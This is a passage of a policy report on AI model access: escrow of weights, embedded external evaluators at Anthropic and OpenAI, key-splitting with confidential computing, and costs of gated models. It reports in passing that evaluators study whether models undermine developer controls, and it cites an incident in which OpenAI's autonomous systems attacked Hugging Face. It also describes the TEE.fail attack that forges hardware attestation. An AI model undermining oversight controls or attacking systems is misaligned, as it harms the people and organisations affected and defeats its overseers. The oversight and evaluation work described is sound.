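Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the order targeted the program's function. The government could make a similar argument about a model that writes code for cyberattacks. The argument would be harder to make about a model whose supposed danger was political propaganda, because the objection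 would be to the content of its output.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, and to stop a film, had to go to court and prove that it wasn't protected speech. The court then had to rule promptly. Courts may require fewer protections when a licensing rule doesn't depend on content, which might be true of a rule based only on the amount of computing power.

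For weights, the protections in *Freedman* could mean a fixed deadline for the decision, written reasons and a fast appeal. They would be useful even if a court later decided that weights aren't speech, because a developer would know how long it had to wait and what it had to answer. The letter to Anthropic contained neither a deadline nor reasons. *Freedman* might not apply to that letter, because it concerned access to a service rather than publication, but an open-weight developer that received a similar letter would have a stronger claim to these protections.

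The end of the encryption dispute also suggests an alternative to licensing. From 2000, people could publish most encryption source code online without waiting for approval, as long as they notified the government. A similar rule could require developers of powerful models to notify the government a few weeks before release. Officials would then have time to test the model and warn defenders, but the developer would still decide whether to publish it.

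## What does escrow add?

Escrow can keep a customer's model running after its developer goes out of business, without giving the customer the files before then. A related practice, escrowed review, lets an outsider inspect a model or its training data without keeping a copy. Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades, but most company publications about AI escrow come from firms that sell it. Escrowed review has a longer public record, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies.

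### How software escrow works

*Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) dates the practice to the 1980s, when businesses were coming to depend on software from suppliers that might fail. A customer usually received a compiled program, which it could run but not easily repair. The customer wanted a way to get the source code if the supplier failed, and the supplier didn't want to hand it over before then.

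Escrow solves this with three parties. The developer is the depositor, the customer is the beneficiary, and a neutral agent holds the files. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that acts as an agent, describes four stages:

1. Deposit: the developer uploads the source code, the instructions for building the program and any databases it needs.
2. Maintenance: the developer updates the deposit so that it matches the version customers are using.
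3. Verification: the agent checks that the files are complete and, for a higher fee, that they produce a working program.
4. Release: if one of the agreed conditions occurs, the agent gives the files to the customer.

Common release conditions include insolvency, the end of support and a serious breach that the developer doesn't fix. Failure to update the deposit can also be a condition, which gives the developer a reason to keep it current. After a release, the customer may normally use the files only to maintain its own system and may not resell them.

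A release takes time because the agent can't just take the customer's word that the developer has failed. *What is AI escrow?*, by the escrow company Codekeeper, explains that the agent first notifies the developer and allows a period for objections. If the developer objects, the two sides may have to go to arbitration. A hospital that used the model to summarise patient notes would need another way to summarise them while it waited.

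Escode gives typical prices of £750 to £1,250 for setup, £1,400 to £1,850 a year for storage and administration, and £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification. The first year with one verification would cost £3,650 to about £18,000, or more for a complicated system. The developer usually pays for setup and the customer for the rest.

### What a model deposit needs

Ryan and Sweet, who both work for the escrow provider SES Secure, argue that an AI deposit needs both the code and the underlying data. That depends on what the customer wants to do after a release, because only retraining requires the data:

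| What the customer wants to do | What the deposit needs |
|---|---|
| Keep the same model running | Weights, tokenizer, inference code, settings, and a list of the software and hardware it runs on |
| Keep a product built on the model running | All of the above, plus the product's standing instructions to the model, its links to other systems and the customer's own records |
| Retrain the model | Weights, tokenizer and settings, plus the training code, hyperparameters and training data |

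The last row is the hardest to fill. Codekeeper notes that a developer may not have the right to deposit data it licensed from someone else. For data, Escode's list for AI deposits includes only "training data schemas", which document how the data is structured and processed. A customer could use them to prepare new data in the same format, but not to recreate the original data.

Many companies that sell AI products add their own instructions and software to a hosted model from a company such as OpenAI, and don't have the model's weights. Escode suggests depositing the keys that give access to the model. But those keys belong to the seller's account, and will stop working if the seller fails and nobody pays the bill, or if the provider closes the account. The customer would do better to arrange its own account with the provider and use the escrow to recover the seller's instructions and software.

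Codekeeper recommends updating an AI deposit automatically every day. This makes sense for instructions and settings, which developers change often, but a finished model's weights change only when the developer retrains or modifies them. Uploading a one-terabyte model takes more than two hours on a one-gigabit connection, and an escrow agent that kept every daily copy would accumulate 365 terabytes a year. The developer could instead upload the small files daily and the weights once per version.

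### Proving that the deposit runs

An escrow agent can easily check that a file arrived undamaged, but showing that someone else could run the model with only the deposited files is harder. Codekeeper warns that an AI deposit can pass the first check and still fail because some of the weights are missing or a workflow relies on a feature of the developer's own platform. In its most thorough verification, engineers rebuild the system in an isolated environment and confirm that the model loads and answers prompts.

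That test needs a lot of hardware for a large model. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators (the chips that run AI models) has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The agent would need at least 13 accelerators, in practice two servers, to hold the weights alone, and the model also needs memory for each request it handles. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need at least 25 accelerators, or four servers.

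Eight Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, cost more than $200,000 when Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues priced them in 2025. Buying the chips for two servers would therefore cost over $400,000, far more than any agent could recover from a £15,000 test. Renting 16 H100s for a day would cost $1,152 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, and the engineers' time would probably cost more than that. But the agent would have to put the developer's secret weights on a cloud company's machines, which the developer might not allow. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server may be enough for the same model.

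The agent should also check that the deposited model is the one the customer has been using. It could send the same few hundred questions to the deposited model and the live service and compare their scores. The answers may not match word for word, because small rounding differences between hardware can change the text, but a large gap in scores would suggest that the developer had deposited an older or weaker version.

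### If the developer goes bankrupt

Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company can "reject" a contract, which means it stops carrying it out and owes the other side damages it may never pay in full. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a customer whose licence had been rejected also lost the right to use the licensed technology. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

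Section 365(n) lets the customer keep its existing rights to the licensed intellectual property for the rest of the contract, as long as it keeps paying any royalties. It also protects the customer's rights under supplementary agreements, which can include an escrow agreement. It doesn't make the bankrupt company fix faults or supply new versions.

The protection might not cover model weights, because the Code limits "intellectual property" to a list that includes patented inventions, copyrighted works and trade secrets. Weights may have no copyright, but they could well be trade secrets if the developer has kept them private and deposited them with an agent who promised confidentiality. If the developer has published the weights, the customer can download a copy.

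If a court decided that weights weren't intellectual property, the customer could still rely on *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract is a breach and doesn't cancel rights the contract has already granted. That case concerned a trademark licence, which the Code's list also leaves out.

The wording of the escrow agreement could matter more than any of this. Someone who only sends requests to a hosted model may have no licence to the weights, and section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects only licensees. The agreement should therefore grant the customer a licence from signing, even though the customer can't use it until a release. Escode and Codekeeper both list insolvency as their first release condition, but US bankruptcy law generally doesn't enforce a term that changes a contract just because one side is bankrupt.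 A condition such as "the service has been down for ten days" is safer because it depends on what the developer does.

### How much do customers use AI escrow?

Codekeeper writes that large buyers in finance, healthcare and the public sector are beginning to ask for AI escrow. This is plausible, since the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers, and escrow can be part of such a plan. But neither Codekeeper nor Escode describes a particular model that an escrow agent holds, or a customer that recovered one after a developer failed. The two satisfied customers Escode quotes don't mention AI. Escrow agreements are usually confidential, so AI escrow may be in use despite the lack of public examples, but buyers have little evidence about it apart from the sellers' descriptions.

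Codekeeper also suggests release conditions specific to AI, such as a price rise above an agreed limit or the withdrawal of a model version without enough notice. A small developer that badly wants a bank's business might accept these. The largest developers have much less reason to, because an ordinary dispute about price could lead to the release of their most valuable files.

For many customers, an open-weight model is simpler insurance than escrow. They can keep their own copy and test it whenever they like, and they don't have to prove that the developer has failed. Escrow is more useful when the model they need doesn't have open weights, or when the developer has fine-tuned it on private data.

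### Inspecting files without taking a copy

Escrowed review is for people who want to know what is in a model but don't need to run it themselves. Governments and courts had worked out most of the practical details before anyone applied them to large AI models.

Microsoft has let governments examine the source code of Windows and other products since 2003. It later opened transparency centres in several countries, where officials can study the code in a secure building but can't take it away. Governments can check the code for backdoors, and Microsoft avoids sending out copies that might leak. In 2004, part of the Windows 2000 source code appeared online, apparently from Mainsoft, a company that had licensed it.

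The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain went further because an oversight board published a report on the centre's work and findings every year from 2014. The centre opened in 2010 to examine equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff had British security clearances. In 2019 the board described serious faults in how Huawei built its software. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, an encryption library, which makes it very hard to be sure that a security fix reaches all of them. British officials didn't think the Chinese state had planted the faults.

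The board also reported that the centre couldn't be sure the source code it examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning code into finished software was so inconsistent that the centre struggled to reproduce the software. Years of inspection by cleared experts had shown that the engineering was poor, but could give only limited assurance about the equipment in use.

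Courts have ordered or approved similar inspections of AI training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their experts worked at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but couldn't copy the data into them.

In a separate case, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines to search for their articles. In November 2024, after the newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, so the newspapers had to redo much of the search. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested. A neutral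 host would have avoided the argument about motives and could have kept backups that neither side controlled.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators see the private information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

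The METR reviewers work at Anthropic and no neutral party holds the files, so this isn't escrow in the strict sense. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic supplies the six-member team's equipment and workspace. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

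METR published its first reports under this kind of access on November 5. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

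Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning. The Huawei board's readers were better off, since the board could describe particular faults in the code.

Anthropic didn't prevent METR from publishing its disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is fairly good evidence that METR's right to publish is real, because a company probably wouldn't want this made public about its own warning system.

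### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a similar programme a month later. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
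| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful results | Sets its own priorities, within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no publication about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

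Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff were to get access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI hadn't released, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and pays for computing power, but it doesn't pay Transluce. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if removals affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version.

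Transluce will therefore study an internal model, but the public will read only about released ones. If the worst problem is in the internal model, the board committee will be the only outside check on what OpenAI does about it. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is more favourable on redactions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

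OpenAI can also affect when assessors' findings are published. Its principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a report that describes a way around OpenAI's safeguards, just as security researchers wait for a patch before publishing. It is harder to justify for a conclusion about whether OpenAI kept its promises, since nobody could use that conclusion in an attack.

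Critics think the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Some of those employees need OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work.

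His point about force applies to both companies. They chose their reviewers and can decline to renew the arrangements. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September, a month before the METR announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to different degrees of openness, so differences between their reports may reflect the agreements as much as the models. A common minimum standard for access and publication would help. Transluce plans to report its conditions against one such standard, published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

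### Weights that need several keys

A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several parties, so that nobody can run the model alone. For example, the developer, a government agency and a nonprofit could each hold a share, and any two of them could unlock the weights.

The usual way to split a key among several parties is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each party one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One party alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three parties, the developer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real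 systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

The number of shares required to unlock the model is a political choice as much as a technical one. If all three parties must agree, each has a veto, and losing one share locks the model permanently. If two are enough, the developer and the nonprofit could unlock the model over the government's objection.

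Ordinary hardware can't enforce this arrangement once the parties have used their shares. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer could then save an unencrypted copy and no longer need the key. To prevent this, the parties would need processors that decrypt the weights only inside protected memory, where even the machine's owner can't read them. Some current accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, offer a version of this called confidential computing. The chip can also send the parties a signed statement identifying the software it is running, so they can withhold their shares if that software would let someone export the weights.

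A large model needs this protection on every accelerator, on the processors that control them and on the connections between them. The protection also has to withstand an owner with physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign proof that a machine is secure, which would let an attacker fake that proof. On AMD machines, they extracted keys from software running inside the protected memory, but not the processor's own signing key. Such an attack is easiest for the machine's owner, the party the arrangement is meant to constrain.

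*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes related controls, including model locking and offline licensing, as part of a system for pausing dangerous AI development worldwide. It acknowledges that not all the mechanisms that need hardware changes are ready to deploy. For now, splitting the key is most useful for stored weights. An escrow agent that held only one share of the key couldn't leak the model by itself, and neither could a thief who broke into the agent's systems.

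### Breaches, wrong versions and released copies

That protection matters because an escrow agent may hold files from many developers, which makes it an attractive target, and one break-in could expose them all. Reviewers attract attackers too. METR (2026) reported that in March somebody stole a key it used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Reviewers who work on the developer's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, don't add another place the weights could leak from.

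A reviewer may also examine the wrong version of a model, by accident or because the developer intended it. The reviewer can detect a later substitution by recording a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. If the developer later deposits or publishes a file with the same hash, the reviewer knows it is the same model. The hash doesn't help with a hosted service, because users can't see which file the server has loaded. They would have to trust the developer or rely on the kind of signed statement that TEE.fail showed how to fake.

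Reviewers may need more than the finished model, even if the escrow deposit holds the right file. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier. Its example is a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. According to Apollo, that problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it. To cover those earlier stages, a deposit made on the day of release would need to include intermediate checkpoints and records of how the company used the model internally.

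Once an escrow agent releases the weights, they are as hard to control as any other copy, and the developer may no longer exist to sue anyone who misuses them. One insolvency could also release the same model to every customer with an escrow agreement. If 50 hospitals received the weights, any one of them could leak them, and the developer's creditors would find it much harder to sell the model as a secret.

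## What do access restrictions cost legitimate users?

Public complaints show that access restrictions delay legitimate users, cause jobs to fail, require users to hand over personal data, and prevent some from ever getting the model. Nobody appears to have published a survey or timing study of people who apply for gated models, so it is hard to tell how often these problems occur. The loss of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is better documented, and a study of software developers found little effect on how much work they finished.

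### Refusals without reasons

The closest thing to a count is in *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 models by topic. Access permission was the most common topic for general language models, with 69 of 331 threads (21%). For multimodal models, it was the topic of only 16 of 331 (5%). Most of these access threads concerned Meta's Llama, which accounted for seven of the 21 general models but only two of the 17 multimodal ones.

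Users of the general models raised access more often than deployment, fine-tuning or documentation. This doesn't mean that Meta refuses a fifth of its applicants, because people who get a model within minutes have no reason to post about it, and the study included only models with at least 50 threads.

Many of the complaints are about getting no explanation or no reply. One user suspected that Meta had refused them for calling themselves an "independent researcher". Another wrote that approval normally took less than two hours, but a request for Llama 4 had been pending for three days.

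Forum posts are more detailed, but each describes what one person says happened, usually without a reply from the developer. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user who had got the model from Meta's website didn't know why Meta had refused them on Hugging Face. In *Cannot download models*, sadikkapadia2 listed four requests for Llama models. Meta had rejected three and left one pending, and the error message didn't include a reason.

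In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, another applicant, hallowheart, asked Meta to reconsider denying them access to SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images and video. The applicant listed an affiliation with Harbin Institute of Technology in China and wanted the model for non-commercial robotics research. The United States has restricted exports to that university since 2020, which may explain the refusal. The applicant evidently didn't know the reason and asked whether more information would help.

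Developers can have trouble explaining a refusal even when they want to. Stanford's Shah Lab, which checks applicants' ethics training before it shares its medical models, wrote on Hugging Face's forum that it sometimes rejected people because of errors in their forms, but the website had no box for a reason. The API accepted a reason of up to 200 characters, and according to its documentation, applicants would see it. In practice, they saw only that they had been rejected, with no obvious way to apply again. Someone with the required training could therefore be denied access because of a mistyped certificate link.

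### Fifteen researchers and eight models

Hugging Face gives individual users access to gated models, so each researcher in a laboratory has to request each model separately. If fifteen researchers each need eight gated models, they have to make 120 requests. At five minutes per form, this takes ten hours in total, not counting the wait for decisions. Each new student adds eight more requests.

Even a low refusal rate causes trouble when a laboratory needs many approvals. Suppose fifteen researchers each request access to eight models, and each request independently has a 95% chance of success. The laboratory should expect six refusals among the 120 requests. Each researcher has about a 66% chance of getting all eight models, so around five of the fifteen would lack at least one. The chance that all 120 requests succeed is about 0.2%.

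The real number of requests may be smaller, because authors can group several models under one request, as Meta does with each generation of Llama. If the eight models fell into three groups, the laboratory would need only 45 requests, but a refusal would then block several models.

One researcher could instead download the files and put them on a shared drive. Some licences allow this, but the author then has no record of the other fourteen users.

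### Failures in automated use

Users can also have trouble downloading a model after their access is approved. In the thread *API Access Issue for Gated Model "darkbert-base-cased" Despite Approved Access*, the user Researcher-maker could download a model's files in a browser but not with a script. The first test used an outdated web address. After correcting it, the user confirmed that the access token was valid, but the download still failed with a "not found" error. Someone who tried to help couldn't find the model's page and wondered whether it was private. The thread closed without an answer, so it is unclear whether the fault was the user's, the model author's or the site's.

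Companies often run models in containers, which are packages of software that start the same way on any suitable server. The Dell Enterprise Hub used to offer containers with the model weights inside. It announced that from February 1, 2026 it would offer only containers without weights, which are smaller and let customers update the software and the model separately. These containers download the weights when they start, and for a gated model they need a token from an approved user.

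If a company's servers download gated weights at startup, permission is checked each time a new server starts. If the engineer who owns the access token leaves the company, or the model's author withdraws access, existing servers may keep working while new ones fail. The company might discover the problem only when heavy traffic forces it to start more servers. It can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the weights, if the licence allows it.

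### Exclusion and personal data

Some people can't get a model even if they fill out the access form correctly. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models excludes people who live in the EU, and the June 2026 export order covered foreign staff of American companies. Companies can also choose to exclude whole markets. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

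Applicants also have to give up personal information. Meta's form asks for a birth date, employer and job title, and people Meta refuses have disclosed these without getting access. The SAM 3 applicant's appeal also put a username, university and research purpose on a public page.

Hosted models can burden legitimate users in a similar way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledges that this had "real costs" for its relations with customers. A law firm that had promised clients that no supplier would store their documents might have been unable to use the model.

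### AlphaFold 3: a paper that readers could not check

When a paper relies on a restricted model, readers may be unable to check its results. The best-known case began in May 2024, when *Nature* published a paper about AlphaFold 3. This model, from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. DeepMind had shared the code for AlphaFold 2, but it published neither the code nor the weights for AlphaFold 3. It offered a web server for non-commercial use, which handled fewer kinds of molecules than the model itself.

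Researchers objected almost at once. The biotechnology news site GEN quoted Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, on the emails that circulated within an hour of publication: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed a protest letter to *Nature*. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), he repeatedly asked for the code during the review and never received it.

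DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. It said its server balanced access for research against protecting its business interests, according to a later *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, seemed to suggest biosecurity as a reason, but an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists, pointed out that DeepMind had never said so. The reason matters because a developer worried about biological weapons would ask what applicants plan to do, while one protecting a drug business would keep out companies.

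DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 mostly kept out companies. Within days of publishing the paper, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on November 11, 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but people had to apply for the weights. The weights are limited to non-commercial work by or for organisations such as universities, charities, news organisations and government bodies, according to the terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* notes that nobody may use the model's predictions for commercial activities either. IndiaAI (2024), an Indian government site, reported that the model was "now open", which overstated what most people could do with it.

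Google DeepMind asks people requesting the AlphaFold 3 weights to give accurate, up-to-date details on a form, and Google grants access at its "sole discretion". The company aims to answer within two to three business days. People may use the weights only if they get them directly from Google. Google DeepMind's instructions still described this process in June 2026.

For academic readers, the main gap in reproducibility therefore lasted about six months. It continues for companies, and for anyone whose application Google refuses.

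Other groups built models similar to AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before DeepMind shared its weights. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 that November and Boltz-2 in June 2025, both licensed for commercial use. ByteDance's Protenix and an early version of OpenFold3, from a consortium of universities and companies, also allow commercial use. A drug company in 2026 can download any of these without asking DeepMind. But they have different weights, so researchers can't use them to verify the exact results in the *Nature* paper, and their accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 varies by task. DeepMind's restriction seems to have delayed commercial users and made other groups repeat expensive training, without keeping the capability exclusive for long.

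### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no warning when the export order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every tool that called either model, including under another name or as an automatic fallback. Companies that replaced a model might also have to run new checks, for example to confirm that the substitute met their promises to their own customers. Those with foreign staff had to work out which of these employees had been able to use the models.

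In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for losing access. Other Anthropic models stayed online, so most customers had an alternative.

The restored service also had tighter usage limits as well as stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic, subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, and had to pay for usage credits after that. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reported that this period was shorter than the company had first offered. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, adds that standard Enterprise seats included no Fable 5 use. A researcher who repeated a June 10 test in July might also have received more answers from Opus 4.8, because the new safeguards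 sent it more requests.

The shutdown also created a natural experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. It compared their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code on GitHub) with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, so that changes affecting everyone would cancel out.

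The suspension of Fable 5 made little measurable difference to developers. Those with access to the model had 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the real effect could be zero. Each developer opened about 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

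There could be a real loss that these figures don't show. Almost 93% of the group's pull requests were already merged within a week before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. The study didn't measure how long the work took or how hard it was. These developers had also had the model for only three days. A company that had spent a year building a product around one model would probably lose much more, and so might the security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

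After access returned, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, compared with 82.3% in the first three days. The usage cap and stricter filters may explain this, or people may have found that Opus 4.8 was good enough.

### Do restrictions push people to less supervised models?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access can move risks to places where they are harder to see. If people can't get a model or a supervised alternative through supervised channels, Gomes expects some to use unapproved tools or suppliers outside Western regulation, and others to become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

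Restricting access to model weights also raises concerns about inequality between countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so downloading one is one of the few ways they can get a system they control. If developers stop sharing weights, those countries have to send their data to foreign servers or use a weaker model.

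These figures are good evidence that many countries depend on models trained elsewhere, but not that download gates put those countries at a further disadvantage, because most gates admit anyone who accepts the terms. Gates could add to the disadvantage if they exclude particular countries, or if reviewers refuse applicants from those countries more often, but nobody seems to have published refusal rates by country.

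The evidence for displacement is also indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The prohibitions were employers' bans on public services, and the survey didn't show that they increased risky use. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. This is strong evidence that some buyers evade controls on hardware, which is difficult to copy, but it is less relevant to someone deciding whether to wait for Llama or download another model.

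The Fable 5 shutdown looks like a better test, and analysts interviewed by Gordon expected it to help open models from China. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked each developer's share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models:

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
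| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

GLM might have gained users even without the shutdown, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of it, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. This weakens the post's conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Over the whole month, Anthropic lost only 1.5 percentage points. DeepSeek lost 6.8 and Google lost 3.2, although no government had switched off their models. The zeros for GLM are also doubtful, because the post's own daily figures put its traffic at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be almost 2% of the total.

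Chinese models were also popular before the shutdown. Gordon reported that Chinese companies made the four most used models on OpenRouter in the week before it. Price was an obvious attraction. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Llama's decline is equally hard to attribute to its gate. Longpre and colleagues found that among models less than a year old, Chinese developers received 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers 15.8%. The Chinese models included Qwen, which people can generally download without applying. By August 2026, Llama had fallen below 1% of routed traffic, according to Fortune (2026). But people who use Llama through a routing service don't have to pass Meta's gate, because a hosting company has already obtained the weights. Something else, such as price or the quality of newer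 models, must explain much of that fall.

Hua's study does show the same people switching models when one disappeared, but they mostly moved to another model that Anthropic supervised. During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. The study identified models from labels that Anthropic's coding tool adds, so it could have missed people who switched to a Chinese model for some of their work.

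*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found little earlier empirical research on what attracts people to open models or deters them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) builds a mathematical model of whom a developer delays by withholding weights. It allows for users abroad switching to substitutes, but doesn't measure how many people switch.

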